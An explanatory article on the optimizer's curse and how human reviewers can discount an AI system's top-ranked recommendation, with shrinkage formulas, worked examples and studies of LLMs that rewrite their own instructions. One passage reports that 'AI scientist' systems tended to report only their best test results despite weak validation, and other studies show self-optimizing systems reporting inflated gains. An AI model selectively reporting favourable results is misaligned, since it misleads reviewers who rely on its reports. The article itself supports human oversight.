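# How Human Reviewers Should Discount an AI's Top-Ranked Recommendation

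## The reviewer's task and what a discount is

Many AI systems that advise people generate several possible recommendations, score each one, and return the one with the highest score. The person deciding whether to act on it usually sees only that recommendation and its score, such as an estimated saving or a predicted return, and not the alternatives. Because the system chose the recommendation for its high score, the score tends to be too high. The amount by which people mark it down, which can be measured in experiments, may differ from the amount they should mark it down according to statistics.

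In systems that use large language models, according to *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), the model usually generates candidate answers and a verifier scores them to decide which one is returned. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system that works this way on research hypotheses. Some software agents write hypotheses, others criticise them, and a ranking agent runs a tournament that gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, which is used in chess to rate players from their wins and losses. Scientists can then test promising hypotheses in the laboratory, as the team did with drug candidates for leukaemia. The scoring matters a great deal because, according to *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026), research on such systems treats writing plausible hypotheses as largely solved, and the harder problem is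 telling which of them are correct or promising.

The problem predates AI recommendations. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes an imagined executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment with a large expected value. The analysis looks fair to her, but she still feels a bit sceptical. The paper argues that she is right to feel this way, because the highest of many scores is too high on average, even when every score is unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse.

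### Sixteen plans

Suppose an AI draws up 16 plans for cutting an organisation's running costs and estimates how much each would save per year, in thousands of dollars. The plans come from a family whose true savings average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of such plans save between 90 and 110. Each estimate contains an error, and these errors are independent of one another, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Both the savings and the errors follow a normal distribution. The AI shows the reviewer only the plan with the highest estimate. If the reviewer rejects it, the organisation keeps its status quo, an existing reform that saves 115.

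The reviewer is the person who accepts, changes or rejects the AI's recommendation, and each of the 16 plans is a candidate. A candidate's score is the AI's estimate of how good it is, such as 125 for plan 7. Its true value is what it would save on average if the organisation carried it out. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes true value as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power, rather than the three months and $50,000 the analyst actually has. The result in any one year can differ from the true value. A plan with a true value of 118 might save 109 in a bad year, so one disappointing year does not prove that the score was wrong.

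If plan 7 has a score of 125 and a true value of 118, the difference of 7 is noise, the part of a score that comes from chance, such as an unusually cheap month in the accounts the AI used. If the AI chooses plan 7, that difference is also the overstatement, which is the chosen plan's score minus its true value. We need both terms because noise affects all 16 plans and averages zero across them, while overstatement applies only to the winner and its average is not zero.

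The prior is what a reviewer could reasonably believe about a plan before seeing its score. Here it is the bell curve around 100. A discount is the amount the reviewer takes off the score before acting on it, so a reviewer who treats plan 7 as worth 119 has applied a discount of 6. Nobody can read the overstatement off a single plan, and the most a reviewer can hope for is a discount that matches it on average. (Experiments on advice usually record something related, the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the adviser's.)

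The score of 125 is what a reviewer in this position should expect to see. Each score is a true value plus an independent error, and both have a standard deviation of 10, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the typical top score is 100 + 1.77 × 14.1, or about 125. The 1.77 figure appears in Hu and Tang (2026), *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a study of AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best score.

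The reviewer must decide whether to approve a plan that looks 10 better than the status quo. Only about one plan in fifteen from this family has a true value above 115, but a set of 16 contains at least one such plan about two-thirds of the time, so the recommendation is not absurd.

### What the reviewer might lower

"Be sceptical of the recommendation" can mean that the reviewer should doubt the size of the benefit, doubt that this plan beats the other 15, or hesitate to approve it over the status quo. A reviewer can have good grounds for one of these without the others.

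Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish three quantities for experiments in which a firm tests several treatments and adopts the one that did best. The selective winner's curse, which is the overstatement defined above, is the gap between the winner's estimate and its own true mean. The global winner's curse is the gap between the winner's estimate and the true mean of the best treatment. Regret is what the firm loses by adopting the winner instead of the treatment that is really best. Suppose plan 12 is really the best plan, with a true value of 121, but lost to plan 7 through bad luck. The overstatement is then 125 − 118 = 7, the global curse is 125 − 121 = 4, and the regret is 121 − 118 = 3. Regret always equals the overstatement minus the global curse. It depends only on which plan the AI picked, so correcting the 125 without changing the pick does not change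 the regret.

*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives simulation results for a choice among three options with equally noisy estimates. The results show how much confidence in the top option's estimate can differ from confidence in choosing it. The gaps and the overstatement below are in standard deviations of the estimation error.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overstatement | Chance of picking the best option |
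|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, the decision-maker picks correctly nearly three times in four but still expects half a standard deviation too much. The original article gave this overstatement as 0.22 because of an error in the simulation. The overstatement is largest when there is no gap, but a "wrong" pick then does no harm because the options are equally good.

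Correcting for overstatement often doesn't change which option ranks first. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated an evaluator who ranks 30 charities by estimated lives saved, with true effects twice as spread out as the errors. The winner's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, but the top-ranked charity was the best one in slightly more than half of the runs. When every estimate is equally uncertain, the standard correction pulls them all towards the same prior by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026): the curse is that a naive estimate of the decision's value is too high, not that the optimizer decides badly.

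Approval is different because it compares the plan with an alternative outside the contest. For a single decision, Hu and Tang derive the rule that the best candidate should be adopted only if its estimated gain over the incumbent is still positive after correction. Plan 7's estimated margin over the status quo is 10, so a reviewer who discounts it by 4 or 9 approves it, while one who discounts it by 11 does not. If the status quo had saved only 95, the discount would have had to exceed 30 to change the decision. The same discount can therefore decide one review and have no effect on the next. A switching cost narrows the margin. If abandoning the current reform costs 3, plan 7 has to be worth more than 118 to be approved.

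A discount too small to change whether a plan is approved can still matter for later spending. If an organisation approves plan 7 and then commits the full 125 to other spending, it has a budget shortfall of 7 if the true value is 118, even though approving the plan was correct.

### Selecting plans and selecting evidence

So far the AI has chosen among plans. It could also take one plan, run 16 simulations of it, and show the reviewer the most favourable. The reviewer's page might look the same in both cases.

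The top score among 16 competing plans is high partly through luck and partly because better plans tend to score higher. If the 16 scores instead come from simulations of one plan, they all share the same true value, so the winner's lead is entirely luck. For a plan with a true value of 100 and errors with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 16 results would average about 118, and the extra 18 would be no reason to rate the plan more highly.

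*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) models this sort of selection with a sender who sees N pieces of evidence and can show up to K of them. Its examples are a journalist who picks stories about a candidate, a defence lawyer, and a firm that advertises some of its product's features. Every item shown is genuine, but the sender shows the K most favourable. In theory, the receiver should grow more sceptical as N rises, because a larger pool nearly always contains something favourable.

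Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, gives a numerical example of the difference. Students' true ability follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an observed mark is ability plus an error with the same spread, and colleges admit students whose mark is above 0. A college professor wants to estimate the ability of an admitted student with a mark of 1. Admission selected among students, each with one ability and one mark, so the best estimate is 0.5. A school teacher also estimates ability, but under a rule that only above-average marks count. Here the student's ability is fixed first and the selection applies only to the marks, as if the student had resat the exam until they got an above-average mark. The same mark of 1 now supports an estimate of only 0.10.

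The two cases therefore need different corrections. For a plan that beat other plans, the reviewer needs the prior and the size of the errors. The statistician Philip Dawid argued that someone who has both and combines them properly does not need to adjust further for selection, a position that Rasines and Young (2020) examine in *Bayesian Selective Inference*. For hand-picked evidence, the reviewer also needs to know how many results there were and what rule was used to select this one.

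Dawid's position depends heavily on the prior being right. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 cases and picked out the 932 most striking. With the correct prior, 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% of those 932 cases. With a flat prior, which treats every true value as equally plausible, they contained it in only 65%. Rasines and Young add that the kind of selection is not always clear, and they recommend making the extra adjustment anyway. This protects against overstatement, but it can make the discount too large. In the student example, a reviewer who treated an ordinary contest between plans as hand-picked evidence would write down 0.10 when the correct value is 0.5.

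An AI system can do both kinds of selecting in one run, and the finished product may not show it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which run experiments and write up the results as papers. Both tended to report the experiments with the best results on the test data, even when training or validation results were weak. A language model checking for this and other flaws classified papers correctly 51% of the time from the paper alone, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

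### Discounting too little and too much

A reviewer who discounts too little approves plans that are worse than what they replace. If the plan marked 125 has a true value of 108, approving it costs the organisation 7 a year compared with the reform it gave up. A reviewer who discounts too much rejects plans that are better. Rejecting a plan with a true value of 121 costs 6 a year, and this loss is harder to notice because nobody sees what the plan would have saved.

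Uncorrected estimates can greatly overstate gains. Bastani and Bastani (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that common ways of evaluating a policy learned from data can report gains of around 60% when the true effect is zero. Of the 55 *Management Science* papers they sampled, 53 used these flawed methods. Hu and Tang measured the gap between reported and real gains for GEPA, a program that rewrites an AI's instructions and returns the version with the best validation score. With only 16 validation items, GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 percentage points on a question-sorting task, where the real gain was 19.2. It reported a gain of 18.8 points on sorting banking queries, where the real gain was 1.2, and 6.2 points on school mathematics, where the new version was 0.9 points worse than the original. Someone who believed these reports would have been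 right to adopt the new version for question sorting but wrong to adopt it for mathematics.

Too much caution can also make results worse. In the same study, runs that required each change to pass a strict statistical test gave up most of the available gain on the question-sorting task. They ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below runs that accepted any change with a better score. Berman and colleagues warn of a related problem for firms with an established default. Correcting an estimate for bias usually makes it less precise, so a firm may drop a better new treatment because it can't say with confidence that the treatment is better.

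*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows that distrust can lead to most proposals being rejected even when most would benefit both sides. In its model, a proposer picks one policy from a private set, and a responder, who often cannot judge its merits, approves it or keeps the status quo. In an example with eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder can judge, the proposer offers something good for both sides about 84% of the time. The responder who cannot judge approves only 17% of proposals, and about a third pass overall. Both parties would do better if someone drew a policy at random. The rejections are rational because the proposer may be serving its own interests. By contrast, a reviewer facing honest but noisy scores has reason to lower the top recommendation's score, but no reason yet to suspect a motive behind it.

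## Why the best of many scores is too high

### Three worthless options

Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* begins with three options that are all worth zero. An analyst scores each of them, and each score contains an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If someone chooses an option before seeing the scores, its score is correct on average, but the highest score always contains the largest of the three errors. The highest score is above zero unless all three errors are negative, which happens only one time in eight. Its average is 0.85, all of which is overstatement because the option is worth zero.

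The average best score rises with the number of options. It is 0.56 for two worthless options, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and about 2.04 for thirty. The rise slows because a new score raises the maximum only if it beats the best one so far. Going from two options to four adds 0.47, and it takes another six options to add about the same amount.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof of the effect that assumes only that the scores are unbiased. The options don't have to be worthless, and the errors don't have to follow a bell curve. Here, the winner is the option with the highest score, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. They may be the same option.

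1. The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's score, because it is the highest of all the scores.
2. The winner's true value is no higher than the best option's true value.
3. So the winner's score minus its true value is at least as large as the best option's score minus *its* true value.
4. The best option is the same option whatever the scores turn out to be, so the error in its score averages zero.

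The winner's average overstatement therefore can't be negative. It is above zero if another option sometimes outscores the best one.

With three options, the top score overstates its option's value by less as the true values move apart, because the best option then gets the top score more often and the error in its score averages zero. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction shows this overstatement shrinking much more slowly than the original article did.

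| Gap between neighbouring true values | Overstatement printed in 2006 | Corrected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 2.6 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Smith and Winkler don't describe the simulation error behind the original figures. But the printed figures are within about 0.01 of the global winner's curse, which compares the top score with the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one. If that was the error, the two columns should differ by the regret, and they do. With a gap of 2, the analyst picks the wrong option 8% of the time and nearly always loses 2 by doing so. The average loss is therefore 0.16, which matches the difference between the columns (0.21 − 0.05). The mistake matters because readers of the printed column would conclude that modest differences between options nearly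 remove the problem. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the incorrect figures.

So far the errors have been independent, but real scores often share an input. In Smith and Winkler's example, the plans for developing one oil field may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. Suppose two plans are equally good and each score is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high three times in four, and the top score is 5 too high on average. If the errors always match, the top score is too high half the time and too low half the time, so its average error is zero. If the errors are always opposite, the top score is always 10 too high.

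An AI that uses one forecast of energy prices for all 16 of its cost-cutting plans is in a similar position. An error in the forecast that moves every score equally does not affect which plan wins and, if the forecast is unbiased, adds nothing to the average overstatement. It can still make all 16 scores too high in one particular run. (An error that leans the same way in every run is a different problem, because it doesn't average out.)

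### The general formula

The AI's 16 plans differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead over the average plan is real. The rest is luck, and the winner's score is too high by that amount.

How far the top score exceeds the average depends on the number of plans and how spread out their scores are. For the 16 plans, the typical top score is 125 and the average is 100, a difference of about 25.

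How much of the lead is luck depends on the reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variance (the standard deviation squared) that comes from real differences between plans. True values and errors both have a standard deviation of 10, so the reliability is 10² / (10² + 10²), or 0.5, and on average half of the lead is real. This is because each score is 100 plus the plan's real advantage and its error, which are independent and come from the same bell curve. If someone knows only that the two add up to 25, they have no reason to expect one to be larger than the other, so each accounts for 12.5 on average. When the two standard deviations differ, the lead divides in proportion to the variances.

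Hu and Tang prove the general result. For K candidates with normally distributed true values and independent, equally large, normally distributed errors:

**average overstatement = (1 − reliability) × standard deviation of scores × expected maximum of K standard normal draws**

The last term is about 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. For the three worthless options, reliability is 0, so the formula gives 1 × 1 × 0.85. If reliability is 1, the scores contain no error and the overstatement is zero. Animal breeders have long used the same relation, the breeder's equation, to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will show up in their offspring.

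The formula gives these results, in thousands of dollars a year, if the AI draws up more or fewer cost-cutting plans.

| Number of plans | Average top score | Average true value of the winner | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 114.6 | 107.3 | 7.3 |
| 16 | 125.0 | 112.5 | 12.5 |
| 64 | 133.1 | 116.6 | 16.6 |

Searching more plans raises both the winner's true value and the amount by which its score overstates that value. The organisation's existing reform saves 115. The typical winner from 16 plans appears to save 10 more than that but actually saves 2.5 less. The typical winner from 64 plans appears to save 18 more than the existing reform but actually saves only 1.6 more.

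The number of plans matters here only because having more plans tends to raise the top score. If the top plan out of just 4 scored 125, it would also be worth 112.5 on average.

Noisier scoring also raises the winner's average score while lowering its average true value. If the AI halved the standard deviation of its errors to 5, the reliability would rise to 0.8, and the best of 16 plans would score about 119.7 on average and be worth 115.8. With a standard deviation of 20, the reliability would fall to 0.2, and the winner would score about 139.5 and be worth only 107.9. So a reviewer who compares two AI systems by the predicted savings of their top plans could easily prefer the system that picks worse plans.

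### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea first attracted attention in auctions for drilling rights. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) recounts that Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described it in 1971. When several companies estimate the value of the same tract, the one with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so each company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) later formally modeled the engineers' claim and found that it held much more generally.

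Thaler distinguishes two ways a winner can be "cursed". It may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or it may make a profit but find the tract worth less than its experts estimated. The second, milder version corresponds to overstatement. The evidence for outright losses is mixed. One analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another analysis of the same sales, using a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, found that the companies would have made profits. Even so, it found that 12 of 18 major bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

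In these auctions, every estimate is of the same tract, so the differences between estimates are entirely error, as they are when an AI runs 16 simulations of one plan. In 1974, Keith Brown applied the idea to a single firm choosing among many different investment projects, which is closer to an AI ranking candidates. If the firm adopts only a few of the projects it considers, revenues from the adopted projects will tend to fall short of their forecasts, even if the forecasts for the full set are unbiased.

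Selection would produce overstated forecasts among adopted projects even if every forecaster were honest and experienced, but people who see these shortfalls may blame the forecasters. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, cites a survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 companies in which 80% said that revenue forecasts for proposed investments were too high. Of these officers, 37% thought the overstatement was intentional and 36% blamed inexperience. Both explanations may be partly right. Rasmusen points out that a manager can learn to mark forecasts down for the wrong reason, such as a belief that staff become attached to their projects, and still have a sensible rule.

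In 1984, Harrison and March extended the argument to decisions in general and called the gap between outcome and expectation "postdecision surprise". Thaler illustrates their result with a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better its hire will be, and the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations.

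In 2006, Smith and Winkler calculated how large the effect could be and proposed a Bayesian correction. They argued that decision analysts did not understand the effect well, although they cited work by Capen, Brown, and Harrison and March. Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently published a closely related paper in 2007, which other papers have cited only three times.

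The 2007 paper covers a decision tree in which any of many situations could arise. In each situation, the analyst takes the better-looking of two options, then averages the estimates over the situations to value the whole tree. The result is too high by the average of the separate overstatements. If every choice is part of one plan, the overstatements add up instead. Suppose an AI assembles a plan from ten separate choices, each between two equally good suppliers, and its estimate for each supplier has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Each choice adds 0.56 to the overstatement on average, so the plan's estimated total is on average 5.6 too high. A reviewer who asked only how many complete plans the AI had considered would miss this, because the AI compared two suppliers at a time and assembled only one plan.

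### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured the effect in AI systems that make a series of selections. In their main experiments, a language model receives its current instruction, a description of its task and four examples of its mistakes, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The system scores each version on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 test questions. Under a rule called greedy acceptance, the best new version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. The system repeats this process with the same selection set, usually for 20 rounds.

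The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they require, sorting banking queries, and solving school mathematics problems. Most of the models were small versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. Hu and Tang tested how good the instructions really were by scoring them on 600 questions that the system never used for selection.

In one group of runs, they also scored every candidate on the held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task. With 16 selection questions, the real lead of each round's winner over the other candidates was 1% to 51% of its measured lead. Across nine combinations of model, task and software, the formula's predictions of this percentage were off by about 6 percentage points on average. Its predictions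 were too high where a few disastrous rewrites gave the true values a wider spread than a bell curve would.

A rule that accepts only apparent improvements adds to the overstatement. Suppose a rewrite is 5 points worse than the current instruction, and the error in its measured gain has a standard deviation of 5 points. Across all such rewrites, the measured gain is right on average. But among those that appear to be improvements, the measured gain is too high by about 7.6 points on average. This happens even if the model writes only one rewrite per round. A reviewer who sees an AI's recommendation only when it appears to beat the status quo faces this additional overstatement.

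Hu and Tang allowed for it when they compared the model with ordinary runs. Among rewrites that greedy acceptance adopted in the first round, the average overstatement with 16 selection questions was 9.1 points, and the model predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, the average was 3.2 points, and the model predicted 3.8. The errors were larger for particular tasks. For banking queries with 16 questions, the model predicted 7.0 points and the actual overstatement was 12.9, although this comes from only four adopted rewrites.

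They fixed the hypotheses for their main study before the runs began and repeated each condition eight times. The final instruction's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the held-out questions when there were 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. On banking queries with 16 selection questions, the system's own scores rose by 12.5 points over the run, while its real accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

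Using more selection questions also led to better instructions on one task, question sorting. Going from 16 questions to 256 raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller of two models and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger. The increase made no clear difference on school mathematics, where no version of the system gained more than 3.1 points.

A newer Qwen model that started from a competent instruction had less room to improve, and its reported gains were even more misleading. With 16 selection questions, the average reported gain on question sorting was 14.8 points, but real accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On banking queries, the reported gain was 11.7 points and the real gain was 0.2. With 256 selection questions, the reported gain on question sorting was 6.0 points and the real gain was 4.6. On banking queries, the reported gain was 3.6 points and the real gain was 2.0.

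The formula describes one selection on fresh questions, but these systems reuse the same questions every round, so the overstatement builds up. In the main study's greedy runs with 16 questions, the current instruction's score was on average 7.6 points too high in the first three rounds and 13.6 points too high in the second half of the run, after allowing for how easy the questions were for the original instruction. The same thing happened with GEPA, a program that rewrites instructions. After 1,000 evaluations on question sorting, its reported gain was 38.8 points and its real gain was 19.2. In new runs of 2,250 evaluations, the reported gain was 45.0 points and the real gain was 18.5. More search can find better candidates, but here it raised the reported gain without improving the real one.

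Better scoring of the same candidates can help more. Hu and Tang tested this with MIPROv2, a program that chooses from a fixed set of proposed instructions. With 256 validation questions instead of 16, MIPROv2's real gain on question sorting rose from 5.8 points to 11.4, and its overstatement fell from 5.5 points to 0.7. On banking queries, where the candidates were all about equally good, its real gain was close to zero with either number of questions.

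None of the stricter acceptance rules in the main study beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. One rule used pilot runs to estimate how good rewrites usually are, and accepted a new version only if its expected true gain was positive. With 16 questions, it ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average. Another rule picked the winner on half of the questions and required it to win again on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the stricter rules may be no worse than greedy acceptance.

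This is surprising, because the rule based on pilot runs did better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, it beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mostly by accepting fewer rewrites. They suggest that reusing the questions may make greedy acceptance stricter than it looks, because once an instruction has won partly by luck, the next candidate has to beat its inflated score. The experiments don't isolate this as the cause.

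Measuring the gain again on new questions did work. Hu and Tang scored the original instruction and the current one on 64 questions not used in selection. With a 16-question selection set, this took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number the system had already used to score candidates. The gains the system reported were 10.8 points too high on average, and the new measurement removed this bias entirely. It also reduced the typical error of a single report (the root-mean-square error) from 15.5 points to 5.7. Shrinking the scores, which needs no extra evaluations, removed nearly all of the bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points.

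An error of about 6 points is still large when the average real gain in these runs was 6.2 points. A reviewer who relied on 64 new questions would no longer be misled on average, but would often be unable to tell whether a particular new instruction was better than the old one. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

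## How large the discount should be

### The shrinkage formula

A reviewer can calculate the right discount for a score from three numbers: the average true value of comparable candidates, the standard deviation of those true values (s), and the standard deviation of the errors in the scores (e). If true values and errors both follow a bell curve,

**best estimate = average + reliability × (score − average), where reliability = s² / (s² + e²)**

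For the 16 cost-cutting plans, the reliability is 0.5, so the reviewer should discount plan 7's score of 125 by 12.5, to 100 + 0.5 × 25 = 112.5. The existing reform saves 115, so the reviewer should keep it and reject plan 7.

Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it moves scores towards the average, and moves them further when reliability is low. One way to derive it is to treat the average of 100 and the score of 125 as two independent guesses about plan 7. The average typically misses by s, and the score by e. The most accurate way to combine them is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The score's share of the total weight is then (1/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²), which simplifies to s² / (s² + e²).

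Precisions add, so the combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 7.1, compared with 10 for either guess alone. Plan 7 still has about a 36% chance of saving more than 115, but the reviewer rejects it because it saves 2.5 less than that on average.

A plan from this family has to score above 130 before the best estimate of its true value exceeds the existing reform's 115. The best of 16 plans scores above 115, and so looks better than the existing reform, about 92% of the time. It scores above 130 only about 24% of the time, so the reviewer should approve about one in four of the AI's recommendations.

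Picking the plan with the highest shrunk score doesn't bring the optimizer's curse back, provided the prior is right. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it should, because the shrunk scores are just a new set of estimates. Raw scores are unbiased in the sense that if the AI scored one plan many times with fresh errors, the scores would average out to its true value. Shrunk scores are unbiased in a different sense. Among all the plans with a raw score of 125, the true values average 112.5, which is their shrunk score. The reviewer knows the raw score and wants the true value, so the second sense is the one that matters. Picking the highest shrunk score preserves this accuracy because the choice depends only on the raw scores, which the estimates already take into account.

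### Why the number of candidates drops out

The formula doesn't include the number of plans the AI searched. A longer search tends to produce a higher top score, but once the reviewer knows that score, the length of the search doesn't change the discount.

If the reviewer already knows the family's average and spread, and the errors are independent, learning that the other 15 plans all scored below 125 doesn't help them judge whether plan 7 was lucky. Dawid argued more generally in 1994 that a Bayesian estimate already takes account of all the data, so it needs no further correction for selection.

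Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checked this with simulated drug tests. Each run had ten drugs, and the measurement errors had four times the variance of the true effects, so the reliability was 0.2. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the highest measured effect in another 500. The top-ranked drugs had higher measurements, but the line relating true effect to measured effect was almost identical in the two groups, with a slope of 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the top-ranked ones.

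Senn's explanation also shows that the result assumes knowledge real reviewers rarely have. Someone who can write down the prior already knows how the true effects of an endless supply of similar drugs are distributed. That person would learn nothing more about the population from data on ten more drugs, so their estimate of the winner's effect wouldn't change.

### When the number does matter

The table below gives the best estimate of a plan's true value in five situations, depending on how many candidates or simulations it beat. All standard deviations are 10, and in every row except the last, the reviewer knows that the plan scored 125.

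| Situation | Only one | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family's average is 100 | 112.5 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| The family's average is uncertain: 100, give or take 10 | 116.7 | 115.2 | 112.7 |
| The scores also contain an error common to all the plans | 108.3 | 109.8 | 112.3 |
| The score is the best of several simulations of one plan | 112.5 | 109.8 | 105.8 |
| The reviewer knows the plan's rank but not its score | 100.0 | 107.3 | 112.5 |

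If the family's average is uncertain, a single plan that scores 125 suggests that the whole family may be better than usual. The estimate rises to 116.7, and the reviewer should approve the plan. But if 125 is the highest of 16 scores, it is what a family averaging 100 would normally produce. It no longer suggests a better family, and the reviewer should reject the plan. Senn modelled this case as a class of related drugs with an unknown class average. He found that if the reviewer can see every score, the number of candidates and the average of the others both affect the estimate. Knowing that the plan came top then adds nothing, because the scores already show it.

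*Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) gives an exact formula for estimating the winner's true value when a reviewer sees only the winning score. In an example with ten candidates and very noisy scores, a winning score of 3.25 leads to an estimate of 0.40, compared with 0.65 if the reviewer ignores the selection.

They also found that ignoring the selection can make an estimate too low. This happens when the candidates' errors are more alike than their true values, as when the AI uses one forecast of energy prices for every plan. Seen alone, plan 7's score of 125 might be high in large part because the forecast was too favorable. If 15 other plans used the same forecast and all scored lower, the forecast was probably not so favorable, and more of plan 7's score is real. When errors and true values are equally alike, the two effects cancel and the number of candidates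 again doesn't affect the estimate.

Repeated simulations of one plan differ from simulations of independent plans because they all have the same true value. Senn (2013) explains in *Dawid's Selection Paradox* that results for one treatment give no information about another, independent treatment, but samples of the same treatment do give information about each other. If the best of 16 simulations of plan 7 gave 125, the other 15 gave less, which is direct evidence against plan 7 and raises the right discount from 12.5 to about 19.

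A reviewer who knows that a plan ranked first, but not its score, should rate it more highly the more plans it was chosen from. The reviewer can approve the best of 64 plans without seeing its score, because the average winner from a group that size is worth 116.6, but being the best of 16 isn't enough to justify approval.

### Errors that all the plans share

A reviewer who can see all 16 scores can adjust for a shared error directly. Hu and Tang's formula splits the winner's score into two parts and shrinks them separately. The first part, the plan's lead over the other plans, shrinks by the usual reliability because the shared error doesn't affect it. The second part, the gap between the average score and the average the reviewer expected, shrinks much more.

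Suppose the 16 plans score 110 on average instead of the expected 100, and the best scores 135. If the errors are independent, the best estimate for the top plan is 100 + 0.5 × 35 = 117.5, and the reviewer approves it. Now suppose the energy forecast also adds an error shared by all 16 plans, with a standard deviation of 10. The top plan's lead of 25 over the average still adds 12.5 to its estimate. But independent errors would rarely make the average of 16 scores 10 too high, so the forecast is the likely cause, and the group's extra 10 adds only about 0.6. The best estimate is then 113.1, and the reviewer rejects the plan.

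Both calculations use the same 16 scores, so the reviewer can't use the scores alone to tell which is right. But the reviewer can tell from the average score whether the choice between them matters, because the two answers are nearly the same when the average is close to 100.

### When shrinkage changes the ranking

Shrinkage preserves the order of equally noisy scores, but it can reverse the order when some are noisier than others. Suppose the candidates' true values average 0 and their standard deviation, s, is 10. One candidate has a score of 30 with an error standard deviation of 20, and another has a score of 15 with an error standard deviation of 5. Shrinkage reduces the first score to 6 and the second to 12, so the second candidate now ranks higher.

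| Score | Error (e) | Reliability | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2 | 6 |
| 15 | 5 | 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8 | 12 |

The candidate that scored 15 is worth 12, twice as much as the one that scored 30. An AI that ranks by raw score will tend to recommend the candidates it has measured least well, because noisy scores reach the top more easily. A reviewer who sees only the winner can lower its score from 30 to 6 but can't know that a candidate worth 12 lost, so the AI has to shrink the scores before it ranks them.

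### Adopting a change when most changes are harmful

Often the candidates are changes to something that already works, and each score is a measured gain over the current version. Let μ be the average true effect of the changes the AI proposes. Putting μ into the shrinkage formula as the average gives a best estimate of μ + s² / (s² + e²) × (gain − μ). The reviewer should adopt the change if this is above zero, which happens when

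**measured gain > −μe² / s²**

The average cost-cutting plan saves 15 less than the existing reform, so μ is −15. Both s and e are 10, so the measured gain has to exceed 15, which again corresponds to a score of 130. Halving e would lower the required gain to 3.75. This rule also doesn't depend on the number of proposals, as long as the errors are independent.

Hu and Tang's pilot runs show how much μ can change. A small model's first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction for sorting questions raised accuracy by 5.6 points on average, with s at 8.6. Its later rewrites lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, with s at 7.1. With 16 test questions, e might be about 8 points. If the errors were independent, a later rewrite would then need a measured gain of about 12 points to be worth adopting. With 256 questions, e would fall to 2 points and the required gain to less than 1.

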